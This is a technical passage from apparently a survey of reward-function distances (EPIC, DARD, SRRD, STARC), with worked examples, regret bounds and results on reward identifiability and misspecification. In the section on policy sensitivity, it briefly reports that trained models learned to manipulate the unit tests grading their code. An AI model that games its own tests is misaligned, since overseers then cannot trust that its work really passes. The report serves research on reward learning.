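### Objections to DARD's standard form

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's standard reward need not be a shaped version of the original. Shaping adds a function of s′ and subtracts a matching function of s, but the average of R(S′, A, S″) depends on s and s′ jointly. They think it is unclear whether the standard reward ranks policies the same way as the original. Canonicalising a second time can also change the result.

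The fork shows that the ranking can change. Suppose γ is 0.9 and both actions are equally likely. The reward is 1 for turning right, 0 for every other possible move and −10 for the impossible jump from the right room to the left. The standard value of turning right is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The standard value of turning left is 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 × (−10) = 4. Staying in either room has a standard value of zero, so turning left ranks higher under the standard reward, while turning right ranks higher under the original.

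Skalse and colleagues also point out that Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD. A small DARD distance may still mean low regret, but without a proof, some pairs of rewards could have a small distance and a large regret.

Their third objection is that impossible transitions can still affect the distance. They prove this with a cycle of three states, where the agent moves from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1 whatever it does. Two rewards are zero on these moves, so every policy earns zero under both. For any impossible move, one reward gives 1 for the first of two actions and 0 for the second, and the other reward does the reverse.

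For the impossible step from 1 to 3, again with γ = 0.9 and equally likely actions, DARD's last average covers a jump from 2 to 1, because state 2 follows state 1 and state 1 follows state 3. That jump is also impossible, and its average reward is 0.5. The other two averages are zero because they contain only possible moves. The standard values for the two actions are 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 and 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 under one reward, and they are swapped under the other. Every impossible step gives these values, and every possible step gives zero. If all 18 combinations of state, action and next state are equally common, the correlation is −0.993 and the DARD distance is 0.998, which is almost the maximum, even though every policy earns the same return under both rewards.

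This result depends on a coverage distribution that includes impossible steps. Skalse and colleagues draw the state and the next state independently, whereas Wulfe and colleagues take coverage from transitions that occurred. If the coverage distribution includes only possible steps, all the standard values in the cycle are zero and the correlation is undefined.

The objection still applies to real data in other environments. Suppose a second reward for the fork is identical to the one above, except that the impossible jump earns 0. The standard value of turning left is then −0.5 instead of 4, and the other values stay the same. If the coverage data contain left turns, right turns and stays in each room equally often, the correlation is −0.74 and the distance is 0.93, although the two rewards are identical for every possible move. The last average did no visible harm in the experiments, since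 DARD gave a distance of zero to the reward with noise on impossible moves.

Skalse and colleagues also measured how strongly several distances correlated with regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The versions of both distances used here gave impossible transitions the same weight as possible ones, so the comparison may understate DARD's advantage on recorded data.

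### Transitions with no recorded reward

A learned network outputs a number for any transition, though the number may be wrong. But sometimes a researcher has only a log of transitions and their rewards, with no function to query. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies this case. A grid with 100 squares has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of those transitions. More data can't supply the rest, and a short log will also lack many of the possible transitions.

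The usual estimate of EPIC's averages adds up the available rewards and divides by the number of transitions that a complete sample would contain, so each missing transition counts as a reward of zero. As a result, shaping does not fully cancel. If the log contains a fraction v of the transitions out of s, the average cancels only that fraction of Φ(s) and leaves (v − 1)Φ(s). For example, if Φ(s) is 20 and the log contains a quarter of the transitions, the remainder is −15.

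Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the effect in a world with eight states and one action. Every transition has a reward of 1 plus random shaping, with potentials of up to 20 in magnitude and γ = 0.5. Correct canonicalisation should reduce every value to zero. They canonicalised one transition 1,000 times, with new potentials each time. With complete data, EPIC's result was always zero. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about 33% of transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. The leftover shaping was then typically several times as large as the reward.

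DARD varied less in this example because it needs only transitions near s and s′. But its average over moves from S′ to S″ often lacks data, since many of those moves are impossible. Relying on nearby transitions also makes DARD sensitive to which moves in that area each log happens to record.

Dividing by the number of recorded transitions is not enough to repair EPIC. It would cancel Φ(s) completely, but the potentials of the states recorded after s would remain. In a sparse log these states vary with s, so the remaining term varies too and can affect the correlation.

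### SRRD term by term

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages to cancel those leftovers. S₁ contains the states that follow s′ in the data, and S₂ contains those that follow s, except final states. S₃ contains all recorded starting states, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ contains the states that follow those in S₂. The standard value is the sum of the eight terms below, with an average taken in every row after the first. Φᵢ is the average potential over Sᵢ.

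| Term | Moves it covers | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | the step itself | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S₁) | from s′ to the states after it | γ²Φ₁ − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S₂) | from s to the states after it | Φ(s) − γΦ₂ |
| −γR(S₃, A, S₄) | across the whole data set | γΦ₃ − γ²Φ₄ |
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | one step on from S₁ | γ³Φ₅ − γ²Φ₁ |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | one step on from S₂ | γΦ₂ − γ²Φ₆ |
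| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | from any starting state to S₆ | γ²Φ₆ − γΦ₃ |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | from any next state to S₅ | γ²Φ₄ − γ³Φ₅ |

The top four rows cancel Φ(s) and Φ(s′) but leave the potentials of S₁ to S₄. Each of the other four rows starts from one of those sets and cancels its potential. These rows introduce Φ₅ and Φ₆, which each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel too.

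The moves in the last two rows do not follow the dynamics, so many of them will be missing from the log, but some will always be present. Every state in S₁ is also in S₄, so the last row includes the recorded moves from S₁ to S₅. The row above it similarly includes the recorded moves from S₂ to S₆.

SRRD also avoids the joint dependence that Skalse and colleagues criticised in DARD, because each of its averages depends on s alone, s′ alone or neither. If the recorded starting states and next states have the same distribution and none is final, SRRD's standard reward is a shaped version of the original plus a constant. When every state can follow every other and the data are complete, SRRD, DARD and EPIC have the same standard form.

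Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that SRRD removes shaping completely when the data contain every reward the formula uses. They also show, following EPIC's proof, that the regret of the optimal policy goes to zero as the SRRD distance goes to zero.

Their guarantee for incomplete data is weaker than it looks. They define the relative shaping error as the leftover shaping divided by the largest value the standard reward could take. Let M be the size of the largest potential and Z the size of the largest unshaped reward. If the log contains almost all of the moves that follow the dynamics, the error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. But the worst-case bound on the leftover shaping is 2M for all three. The error bounds differ only because the proof divides 2M by 6Z for SRRD, 3Z for DARD and 2Z for EPIC, according to how many terms of each formula still have data. A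 longer formula would have a smaller error bound even if it removed no more shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the bounds may not hold in practice.

### Experiments with incomplete data

The experiments support SRRD better than this theorem does. Nyanhongo and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of it in a 20 × 20 grid and in a similar version of Bouncing Balls, using a separate log for each reward. The shaping was one to five times as large as the reward. A perfect method would give a distance of zero. Averaged over 200 trials, SRRD's distance approached zero with fewer recorded transitions than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the logs covered less than 10% of all transitions, however many episodes they contained. In that setting, EPIC did almost as badly as correlation without canonicalisation.

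Another experiment tested whether a distance could identify which agent a reward came from. The researchers created agents with different policies, recorded their behaviour, and either calculated rewards for it with hand-specified rules or inferred rewards from it. A classifier then labelled each reward by a vote among its nearest neighbours. The table gives the average accuracy over seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records.

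| Rewards | Plain correlation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-specified (7 tests) | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Inferred from behaviour (21 tests) | 68.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 tests and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. Its advantage was larger for the hand-specified rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately shaped. In the drone combat domain, with one inference method, SRRD reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for DARD and 63.7% for EPIC, but most gaps were a few percentage points.

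These experiments show that SRRD is good at recognising rewards that differ by shaping and at grouping rewards by agent. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not train policies on the rewards, so the results are not evidence that a smaller SRRD distance from the true reward leads to a better policy.

### Choosing among the three distances

EPIC is reasonable when the reward values are meaningful for all transitions, as with a handwritten formula, or when a learned reward ignores the next state. It is also the natural choice when the dynamics may change in deployment, provided the learned reward is informative about the transitions that would become possible.

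DARD suits a learned reward that researchers can query freely, in an environment with stable dynamics and an accurate simulator or transition model. Neighbouring moves must also have clearly different rewards. The amount of computation depends on the number of actions. With 64 sampled actions in Bouncing Balls, the last average required 64 × 64 = 4,096 reward evaluations for each of 100,000 steps, or about 400 million.

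SRRD is meant for cases where researchers have a log of rewards but cannot query the reward function for more. It is a poor choice for a learned network whose outputs are unreliable on impossible transitions. If researchers queried the network to fill in missing transitions, SRRD's last two terms would include jumps between distant states, much as EPIC's averages do.

For a language model that answers one prompt, the mismatch comes from the actions. EPIC and DARD both draw the action A independently of the state, so the average for a coding prompt would include replies to emails, which are rarely paired with such a prompt in a reward model's training data. Averaging over several of the language model's answers to the same prompt would avoid these mismatched pairs and still remove any term that depends only on the prompt.

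## STARC: a distance that tracks worst-case regret

EPIC, DARD and SRRD all remove shaping and scale, but none is designed to remove S′-redistribution, the third kind of change that preserves the ranking of policies. They can therefore give a positive distance between two rewards that express the same goal. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances, to be zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and otherwise to grow with the largest loss of true value a developer could suffer by optimising one reward instead of the other. Each STARC distance is computed by canonicalising the two rewards, normalising them and measuring how far apart the results are.

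### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

Canonicalisation replaces a reward function R with a standard version c(R). The function c must be linear, and c(R) may differ from R only by shaping and S′-redistribution. Two rewards must also have the same standard version exactly when they differ only by those two changes.

The most practical choice of c is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Pick any policy, keep it the same for every reward, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under R. Then

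c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is a random next state that follows the transition dynamics for action a in state s. Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution. The two V terms remove shaping, because shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s). The V terms then change by Φ(s) − γΦ(S′), which cancels the γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) that the designer added.

R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) is the expected return from taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, so c(R) is how much better that is than following the fixed policy from the start. In reinforcement learning, this difference is called the advantage of the action.

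In the world with states A and B, suppose the fixed policy chooses actions at random. Under R1 it earns 0.5 per step on average, so V is 1 in both states, and the standard value of going to B is 1 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Under the shaped reward R2, V is 1 in A and −9 in B, so the standard value of going from A to B is 6 − 1 + 0.5 × (−9) = 0.5, the same as under R1. For R1 to R4, VAL gives the same standard values as EPIC because a random action in this world leads to a random state.

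The second step divides c(R) by its size. Any norm works, such as the sum of the absolute values (L1), the square root of the sum of squares (L2) or the largest absolute value (L∞). Skalse and colleagues prove that the range of policy values, max J − min J, is also a norm on canonicalised rewards. If c(R) is zero everywhere, it stays unchanged.

The third step measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, again with any norm. If both steps use the L2 norm, the distance ranges from 0 to 2. R1 is at distance 0 from R2, 2 from R3 and 0.38 from R4, which has the same best policy as R1 but ranks the other policies differently.

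### Policies as points, rewards as directions

We can interpret these numbers using the visit counts from the policy-ordering theorem. Suppose the agent starts in A. Let x be the expected discounted number of moves from A to B, and y the expected discounted number of steps spent staying in B. Here, x and y determine all the other visit counts, so each policy corresponds to a point (x, y) in the plane. Staying in A gives (0, 0), going to B and staying there gives (1, 1), and alternating forever gives (4/3, 0). The policies fill the triangle with these corners. In larger environments they fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

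Each reward function can be drawn as an arrow on this map, pointing in the direction in which a policy's value rises fastest. Under R1, a policy's value is x + y, so the arrow is (1, 1). R2 has very different reward values but also gives x + y, so its arrow is the same. R3 gives −0.1(x + y), so its arrow points the opposite way, and R4 gives 2x + y, so its arrow is about 18 degrees from R1's. Canonicalisation discards whatever doesn't affect the arrow, normalisation discards the arrow's length, and the distance grows with the angle between the two arrows being compared.

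The map usually has far fewer dimensions than the reward function has numbers. For example, with 32 states and four actions, a reward function has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 numbers, while the map has 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions.

### Soundness and completeness

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one, and let J and Ĵ be the values they give to policies. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for every pair of rewards and every two policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

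J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂).

A developer may replace π₁ with π₂ because π₂ scores at least as high under the learned reward. This may reduce true value, but soundness limits the loss to at most U times the distance, measured as a share of the gap in true value between the best and worst policies. Unlike EPIC's original regret bound, soundness covers every such replacement, including those where π₂ comes from training that stopped early.

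A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that every pair of rewards has some π₁ and π₂ with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) and

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂).

The distance must also be zero if each reward gives all policies the same value. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and completeness means that when the distance is large, some replacement could cause a large loss. U and L may depend on the environment and the choice of norms, but not on the rewards.

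R1 and R4 illustrate both definitions. One policy moves from A to B with probability 0.8 at each step and then stays there. It is worth 1.78 under R1 and 2.67 under R4. The alternating policy is also worth 2.67 under R4 but only 1.33 under R1. A developer who uses R4 has no reason to object to a change from the first policy to the second, but the change loses 0.44 under R1, or 22% of R1's range of 2. No other change loses more under R1 without lowering the value under R4. For R1 and its opposite, R3, the worst loss is 100%. The STARC distances are 0.38 between R1 and R4 and 2 between R1 and R3, roughly in proportion to these losses.

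This worst case covers all policies, including ones that training might never produce. A developer who trained to the optimum under R4 would lose nothing. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

### Why both properties hold

The proof of soundness resembles the argument that bounded regret in terms of test error. If two normalised rewards differ by at most δ at every step, a policy's values under them differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy whose value under the learned reward is no lower can therefore lose at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in normalised units. Multiplying by the size of c(R) converts this to units of the true reward.

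The last step relates the size of c(R) to max J − min J. Both are norms on the canonicalised rewards, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other. This step requires finitely many states and actions, because the ratio between two norms on an infinite-dimensional space can be unbounded.

The theorem shows only that U exists, but U can be calculated for one choice of norms. With the range max J − min J as the norm for the second step and L∞ as the norm for the third, the argument gives U = 2/(1 − γ). In the A/B world this is 4, and the distance between R1 and R4 is 0.125, so the loss is at most 50% of the range. The true worst case is 22%. EPIC's bound for the same pair was 34, or 17 times the range. But finding the range of each reward means finding its best and worst policies, which takes the kind of training that direct comparison was meant to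 avoid. U also grows with the time horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 200, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.005.

The proof of completeness uses the map. If the distance is positive, the arrows for the two rewards point in different directions, and Skalse and colleagues show that the angle between them is at least a constant times the distance. The polytope of policies contains a small ball, and the learned value is constant along a line through the ball's centre. The two policies where this line meets the ball's surface tie under the learned reward, but their true values differ by the ball's diameter times the length of the true reward's arrow times the sine of the angle. In the A/B world, the two policies with a value of 2.67 under R4 are the ends of such a line across the triangle.

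### How far two such distances can disagree

Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, and let w be the worst-case loss as a share of the range. Completeness of d₁ gives L₁d₁ ≤ w, and soundness of d₂ gives w ≤ U₂d₂. Therefore d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping the two distances gives d₂ ≤ (U₁/L₂)d₁. So any two sound and complete distances, including any two in the STARC family, agree up to constant factors.

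Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. That is true if constant factors don't matter, but in practice they often do. If d₂ always lies between d₁ and 3d₁, two reward models at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 under d₁ could be at 0.3 and 0.2 under d₂, which would reverse their ranking. The theorem guarantees only that the two distances approach zero together.

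### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC's regret bound multiplies the distance by ‖R‖₂, the root-mean-square size of the true reward. That size can be enormous even when policies differ little in value, because S′-redistribution can add large numbers to the reward without changing any policy's value.

Two more rewards for the A/B world, R5 and R6, show the consequences. R5 equals R1 except that it gives −9 if the agent chooses A and arrives in B, which cannot happen. R6 also gives −9 for that impossible event, but it gives −1 for choosing B and arriving there, where R5 gives 1. Both give 0 for arriving in A. R5 therefore encodes the same goal as R1, and R6 encodes the opposite. The table gives EPIC distances with all eight combinations of state, action and next state equally likely, and STARC distances with L2 for both steps.

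| Pair | EPIC distance (0 to 1) | STARC distance (0 to 2) | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| R1 and R3 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| R1 and R4 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 22% |
| R1 and R5 | 0.86 | 0 | 0% |
| R5 and R6 | 0.10 | 2 | 100% |

In the last row, R5 and R6 have opposite goals, but the shared penalty dominates their correlation and makes the EPIC distance small. If the penalty rises from 9 to 99, the distance falls from 0.10 to 0.01 while the worst-case loss is still the whole range, so no constant U can cover all such cases. EPIC's own theorem still holds, because ‖R5‖₂ rises from 4.5 to 49.5 and its product with the distance stays at about 0.47.

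For this reason, Skalse and colleagues measure the loss relative to the range. They also prove that no distance built like EPIC, which removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, is sound in any environment.

Restricting the coverage distribution to possible transitions corrects both rows in this example: EPIC gives 0 for R1 and R5, and 1 for R5 and R6. This works only because the penalty for impossible transitions is the same in both states, so it shifts EPIC's averages equally. For a version of R5 that gives −9 only when the agent starts in A, the EPIC distance from R1 is still 0.41. Restricting coverage also doesn't help when the large values belong to possible outcomes. For the robot that slips with probability 0.2, a term that gives 20 for success and −80 for a slip averages zero, but adding it to two rewards with opposite goals would make them look similar under EPIC.

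STARC can show a milder version of the same weakness when a state is possible but very rare. Suppose two rewards completely disagree about a choice worth 1 in a common state, but agree about a choice worth 1,000 in a state that the agent reaches once in a million episodes. With L2 for both steps, the rare state dominates the normalisation, so the distance is only about 0.002 even though the worst-case loss is nearly the whole range of expected returns. Soundness still holds, but with a constant U of about 500 or more. Normalising by the range avoids this problem because it weights each state by how often policies can reach it.

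### The dispute over transition dynamics

R5 is also the best argument for EPIC. Suppose a wiring fault swaps the agent's controls, so that choosing A leads to B and vice versa. R1 still gives 1 for arriving in B, but R5 now gives −9, so the two rewards have opposite goals. The STARC distance for the original dynamics was 0, which didn't indicate this problem, while the EPIC distance was 0.86 without any information about the fault. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for such cases.

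Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation. Computing VAL requires only sampled transitions, which are always available in reinforcement learning. If the training and deployment environments differ, a developer can use the deployment dynamics instead. With the swapped controls, the STARC distance between R1 and R5 is 2, the maximum.

This reply is convincing when the developer knows how the dynamics will change or can sample from the new environment, but it doesn't help with unforeseen faults. However, EPIC can give false alarms. If the fault swaps the controls at random on less than half of the steps, R1 and R5 still rank all policies the same way, despite their EPIC distance of 0.86. EPIC also keeps some differences that don't matter under any dynamics, such as the swapped rewards of 1 and 0.5 in Skalse and Abate's counterexample.

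A distance that ignores the transition dynamics can still guarantee a bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues extend EPIC's regret bound to all pairs of policies, with one constant that holds for all transition dynamics, although the bound still scales with the size of the reward. A developer who can list several plausible changes to the environment could also compute a STARC distance for each and use the largest, which would still be a pseudometric and would be sound for every environment on the list.

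### A study of random environments

The comparison of EPIC and DARD in random environments was part of a larger study of 223 distances. Most of the distances combine a way to canonicalise rewards with one norm for normalising them and one for measuring the distance between them. For each pair of rewards, Skalse and colleagues found the best policy for each reward and measured how much value it lost under the other, as a share of the range of policy values under that other reward. They averaged the two losses and calculated each distance's correlation with this average.

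| Canonicalisation | L2 for both steps | Best choice of norms | Worst choice of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

Only the last row contains STARC distances. The table leaves out versions that skip normalisation, none of which had a correlation above 0.333.

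VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation with 40 of the 42 choices of norms. Its best result, 0.873, came from using L1 for both steps. It was also the least sensitive to the choice of norms. Its results still ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, so distances that agree up to constant factors can differ by this much in practice.

A distance outside the STARC family has the highest correlation, 0.876. It removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, and it weights each transition by its probability when measuring the distance. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has a similar effect to removing S′-redistribution, because it ignores impossible transitions and gives little weight to unlikely ones. The best versions of EPIC and DARD also use such weights, and the best version of DARD slightly outperforms VAL with L2. Much of STARC's lead over the standard versions of EPIC and DARD therefore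 seems to come from how those versions treat impossible transitions.

The random environments made that treatment unusually important. Each action could lead to only about five of the 32 states, so about 84% of the numbers in a reward function belonged to transitions that practically never happened. These numbers were drawn independently at random. A handwritten reward would usually follow some pattern across possible and impossible transitions, so its values for the impossible ones would be less misleading.

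The effective sample is also smaller than 49,152 pairs, because the comparisons come in groups of 16 that are not independent. The researchers generated 3,072 pairs of rewards in 192 environments, moved from one reward to the other in 16 equal steps, and compared the starting reward with each step. This gave them many similar pairs, which random generation rarely produces. The study measured regret only for optimal policies, so it tests how well the distances predict the result of complete optimisation, not the worst case over all policies that the theorems describe.

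### Estimation noise in Reacher

Skalse and colleagues also tested a larger environment, Reacher, the simulated robot arm, which has 11 continuous state variables and two continuous action variables. The finite-state theorems do not apply there, but a developer can still estimate VAL by training a neural network to predict the fixed policy's returns, then averaging over sampled transitions. They compared the true reward with four others, using a random policy for VAL and L2 for both steps.

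| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are wrong. Skalse and colleagues think the estimates are too large because the calculation sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive, but this doesn't explain why the estimate for the reversed reward is too small. A fuller explanation is that independent errors in the two standard rewards weaken their correlation. With L2, unrelated rewards are √2, or about 1.41, apart, so noise moves every estimate towards that value, raising smaller distances and lowering larger ones.

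Noise of this kind is worst for small distances, where the regret bound is most useful. An estimate of 0.897 instead of 0 means the noise reduced a correlation of 1 to about 0.60. If it reduced other correlations by the same factor, a true distance of 0.1 would produce an estimate of 0.900, which is indistinguishable in practice from 0.897. A shaped copy of the true reward is therefore a useful control. If its estimated distance is far from zero, the test cannot be used to show that a learned reward is close to the true one. DARD passed this check in Wulfe and colleagues' Reacher test.

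### Similar value, different behaviour

Even an exact distance near zero limits only the loss of value, so two similar rewards can still produce policies that behave very differently. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses how the best policy changes as the reward changes. If two rewards differ by at most δ at every step, their best attainable values differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), so value changes smoothly. But when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best action, so the policy can change abruptly.

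Suppose two polite apologies to the professor, one in a paragraph and one in a numbered list, each have a true reward of 1. One reward model gives the list 1.001 and the paragraph 1, and another does the reverse. Both models are otherwise correct. The best policy under the first model always writes a list, and the best policy under the second never does. Neither policy loses any true value, so this is consistent with soundness.

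The jump is harmless if the true reward includes everything people want. But researchers usually compare a learned reward with a substitute for the true reward, and the substitute may be incomplete. Xu models this by splitting the true reward into a part used for training and a missing part. If two actions tie on the training part but differ on the missing part, a policy can be optimal in training and still choose the worse action. For example, if the professor's email program garbles numbered lists, a substitute that scores only tone and accuracy would not reflect this problem, and neither would a distance from that substitute.

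Xu also interprets several published failures as jumps of this kind. In one, models learned to manipulate the unit tests that graded their code, but the policy trained with a grader that could detect the manipulation didn't cheat. Adding detection changes the reward substantially, so the case illustrates how behaviour depends on an incomplete reward but doesn't test the claim about arbitrarily small changes.

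A bonus for randomness makes the policy change gradually, rather than abruptly, as the reward changes. Xu proves that if training adds α times the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices), a reward change of at most δ shifts the probability of any set of actions in a given state by at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)). With δ = 0.001, α = 0.1 and a single step, the bound is half a percentage point. With γ = 0.99 it is 50 percentage points, so the guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer.

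The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect. If the reference policy writes the list and the paragraph equally often and β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.001 raises the share of lists only from 50% to 50.25%. But the penalty makes the scale of the reward matter, and STARC ignores scale. If the reward model's scores were 1,000 times as large, its STARC distances would stay the same, but the policy would write the list more than 99.99% of the time.

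## What a reward distance can prove about learning methods

A reward distance lets developers prove theorems about how far a method's learned reward could be from the true reward, before they have learned any reward to compare. Suppose people produce data that depend on the true reward, and the method returns some reward that would have produced the same data. If every reward that fits the data is within ε of the true one, the method's error is at most ε, and a sound distance converts ε into a limit on lost value. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* sets out a research programme that includes theorems of this kind.

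### What unlimited data leave open

Even unlimited data rarely single out one reward function, a problem called partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which reward functions remain consistent with several kinds of data. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. If all the remaining reward functions have the same optimal policies, the data are good enough for a developer who will compute an optimal policy and deploy it in the same environment.

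Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally pass that test but few others. They show which actions are best in each state, but not how much worse the others are. In the world with states A and B, suppose one reward gives a penalty of 1 for staying in A and 0.001 for leaving B, and another swaps the two penalties. The best policy under both is to go to B and stay there, so the demonstrations are identical. But the STARC distance between the two rewards, with VAL and L2 as before, is 1.50 out of a maximum of 2, more than the 1.41 between unrelated rewards. An agent that starts in A and never leaves does as badly as any policy can under the first reward, but almost optimally under the second.

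*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a counting argument to show that such pairs exist in any environment with at least two states or at least three actions. In this example, each of the two states has three possible sets of best actions, so there are at most nine patterns. There are infinitely many policy orderings, so at least two of them must share a pattern.

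A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who always acts optimally. In the usual model of noisy rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(b × advantage), where b is larger for more reliable demonstrators. The advantage is measured here against the best policy, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. Under R1, staying in A and leaving B both have an advantage of −1, so with b = 1 the demonstrator makes each mistake 27% of the time. R4 has the same best policy, but the advantages are −1.5 and −0.5, so the error rates are 18% and 38%. R1 and R4 could therefore be distinguished with enough demonstrations. In general, enough demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, so all the rewards consistent with them are at STARC distance zero from each other.

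Noise also makes comparisons more informative. Labellers who never make a mistake reveal only the order of the rewards. They would label the student's three answers identically whether the rewards were 1, 0 and −1 or 1, 0.8 and −1, but using the second reward in place of the first can lose 40% of the range. Labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model would choose the polite apology over the curt excuse 73% of the time under the first reward and 55% under the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Asking about gambles would recover the same information without relying on noise. A labeller offered a choice between the curt excuse and a coin toss over the other two answers would be indifferent under the first reward and take the curt excuse under the second.

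| Unlimited data | What can still vary in the reward | Same policy ordering for all that remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Anything that keeps the best actions in every state | No |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
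| Error-free comparisons of any stretches | Scale, rewards of impossible transitions, sometimes more | Not always |

The last column holds only for the environment that produced the data. If the dynamics change for some state and action, S′-redistribution under the old dynamics can give that pair any expected reward under the new dynamics. Collecting data in several environments narrows the set of possible reward functions, as does combining two data sources when each provides information that the other doesn't.

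### When the model of the person is wrong

These results assume that the method has the right model of how people behave, which is never exactly true. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future by a constant factor per step, but Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature in which people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic. A method with a wrong model of behaviour is called misspecified.

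Let f and g be functions that take a reward and return a policy, where f is the assumed model of human behavior and g describes how people actually behave. The learning method observes g(R), where R is the true reward, and returns a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if R̂ is always within ε of R. They also require that the error be at most ε when f is correct, that f be able to produce every policy that g produces, and that f and g differ. They use a STARC distance that picks the smallest of all equivalent rewards as the standard one, uses the L2 norm both to normalize rewards and to measure the distance between them, and halves the result so that it runs from 0 to 1.

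For noisily rational models, every tolerable departure can be described. A model f is ε-robust to a person's actual behavior g exactly when a person with reward R always acts as f would predict for some reward within ε of R. The method then learns that reward, so its error is at most ε. If someone's true reward is R1 but they behave as if it were R4, the method learns R4, an error of 0.21 on this scale.

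Even a very wrong value of b does no harm, because it only rescales the learned reward, but small errors in the observed policy can. A demonstrator who barely prefers one action to another might choose it 50.1% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in the data can make one look like the other, yet the distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. Considering only rewards above a certain size doesn't help, because shaping can make the numbers large without making the person care more. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour is robust to such errors for any ε below 1. This is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because a person who barely cares also loses little, in the units of their own reward, when the method gets the preference backwards.

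### A slightly wrong discount factor

Their theorem on discounting is harder to dismiss. Let f_γ be a model of behaviour with discount factor γ whose predictions don't change when the reward is shaped with γ. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ, and the choice of action affects the next state somewhere in the environment, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε below 0.5. This holds however close γ₁ and γ₂ are, and whatever discount factor γ₃ the distance uses.

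Suppose an offer gives a reward of 99 now and −100.5 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the offer is worth 99 − 98.49 = 0.51, so a person with that discount factor accepts it. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about −0.50. A method that assumes 0.99 therefore infers a reward that makes accepting worthwhile at 0.99, even though accepting is a mistake at 0.99 under the true reward.

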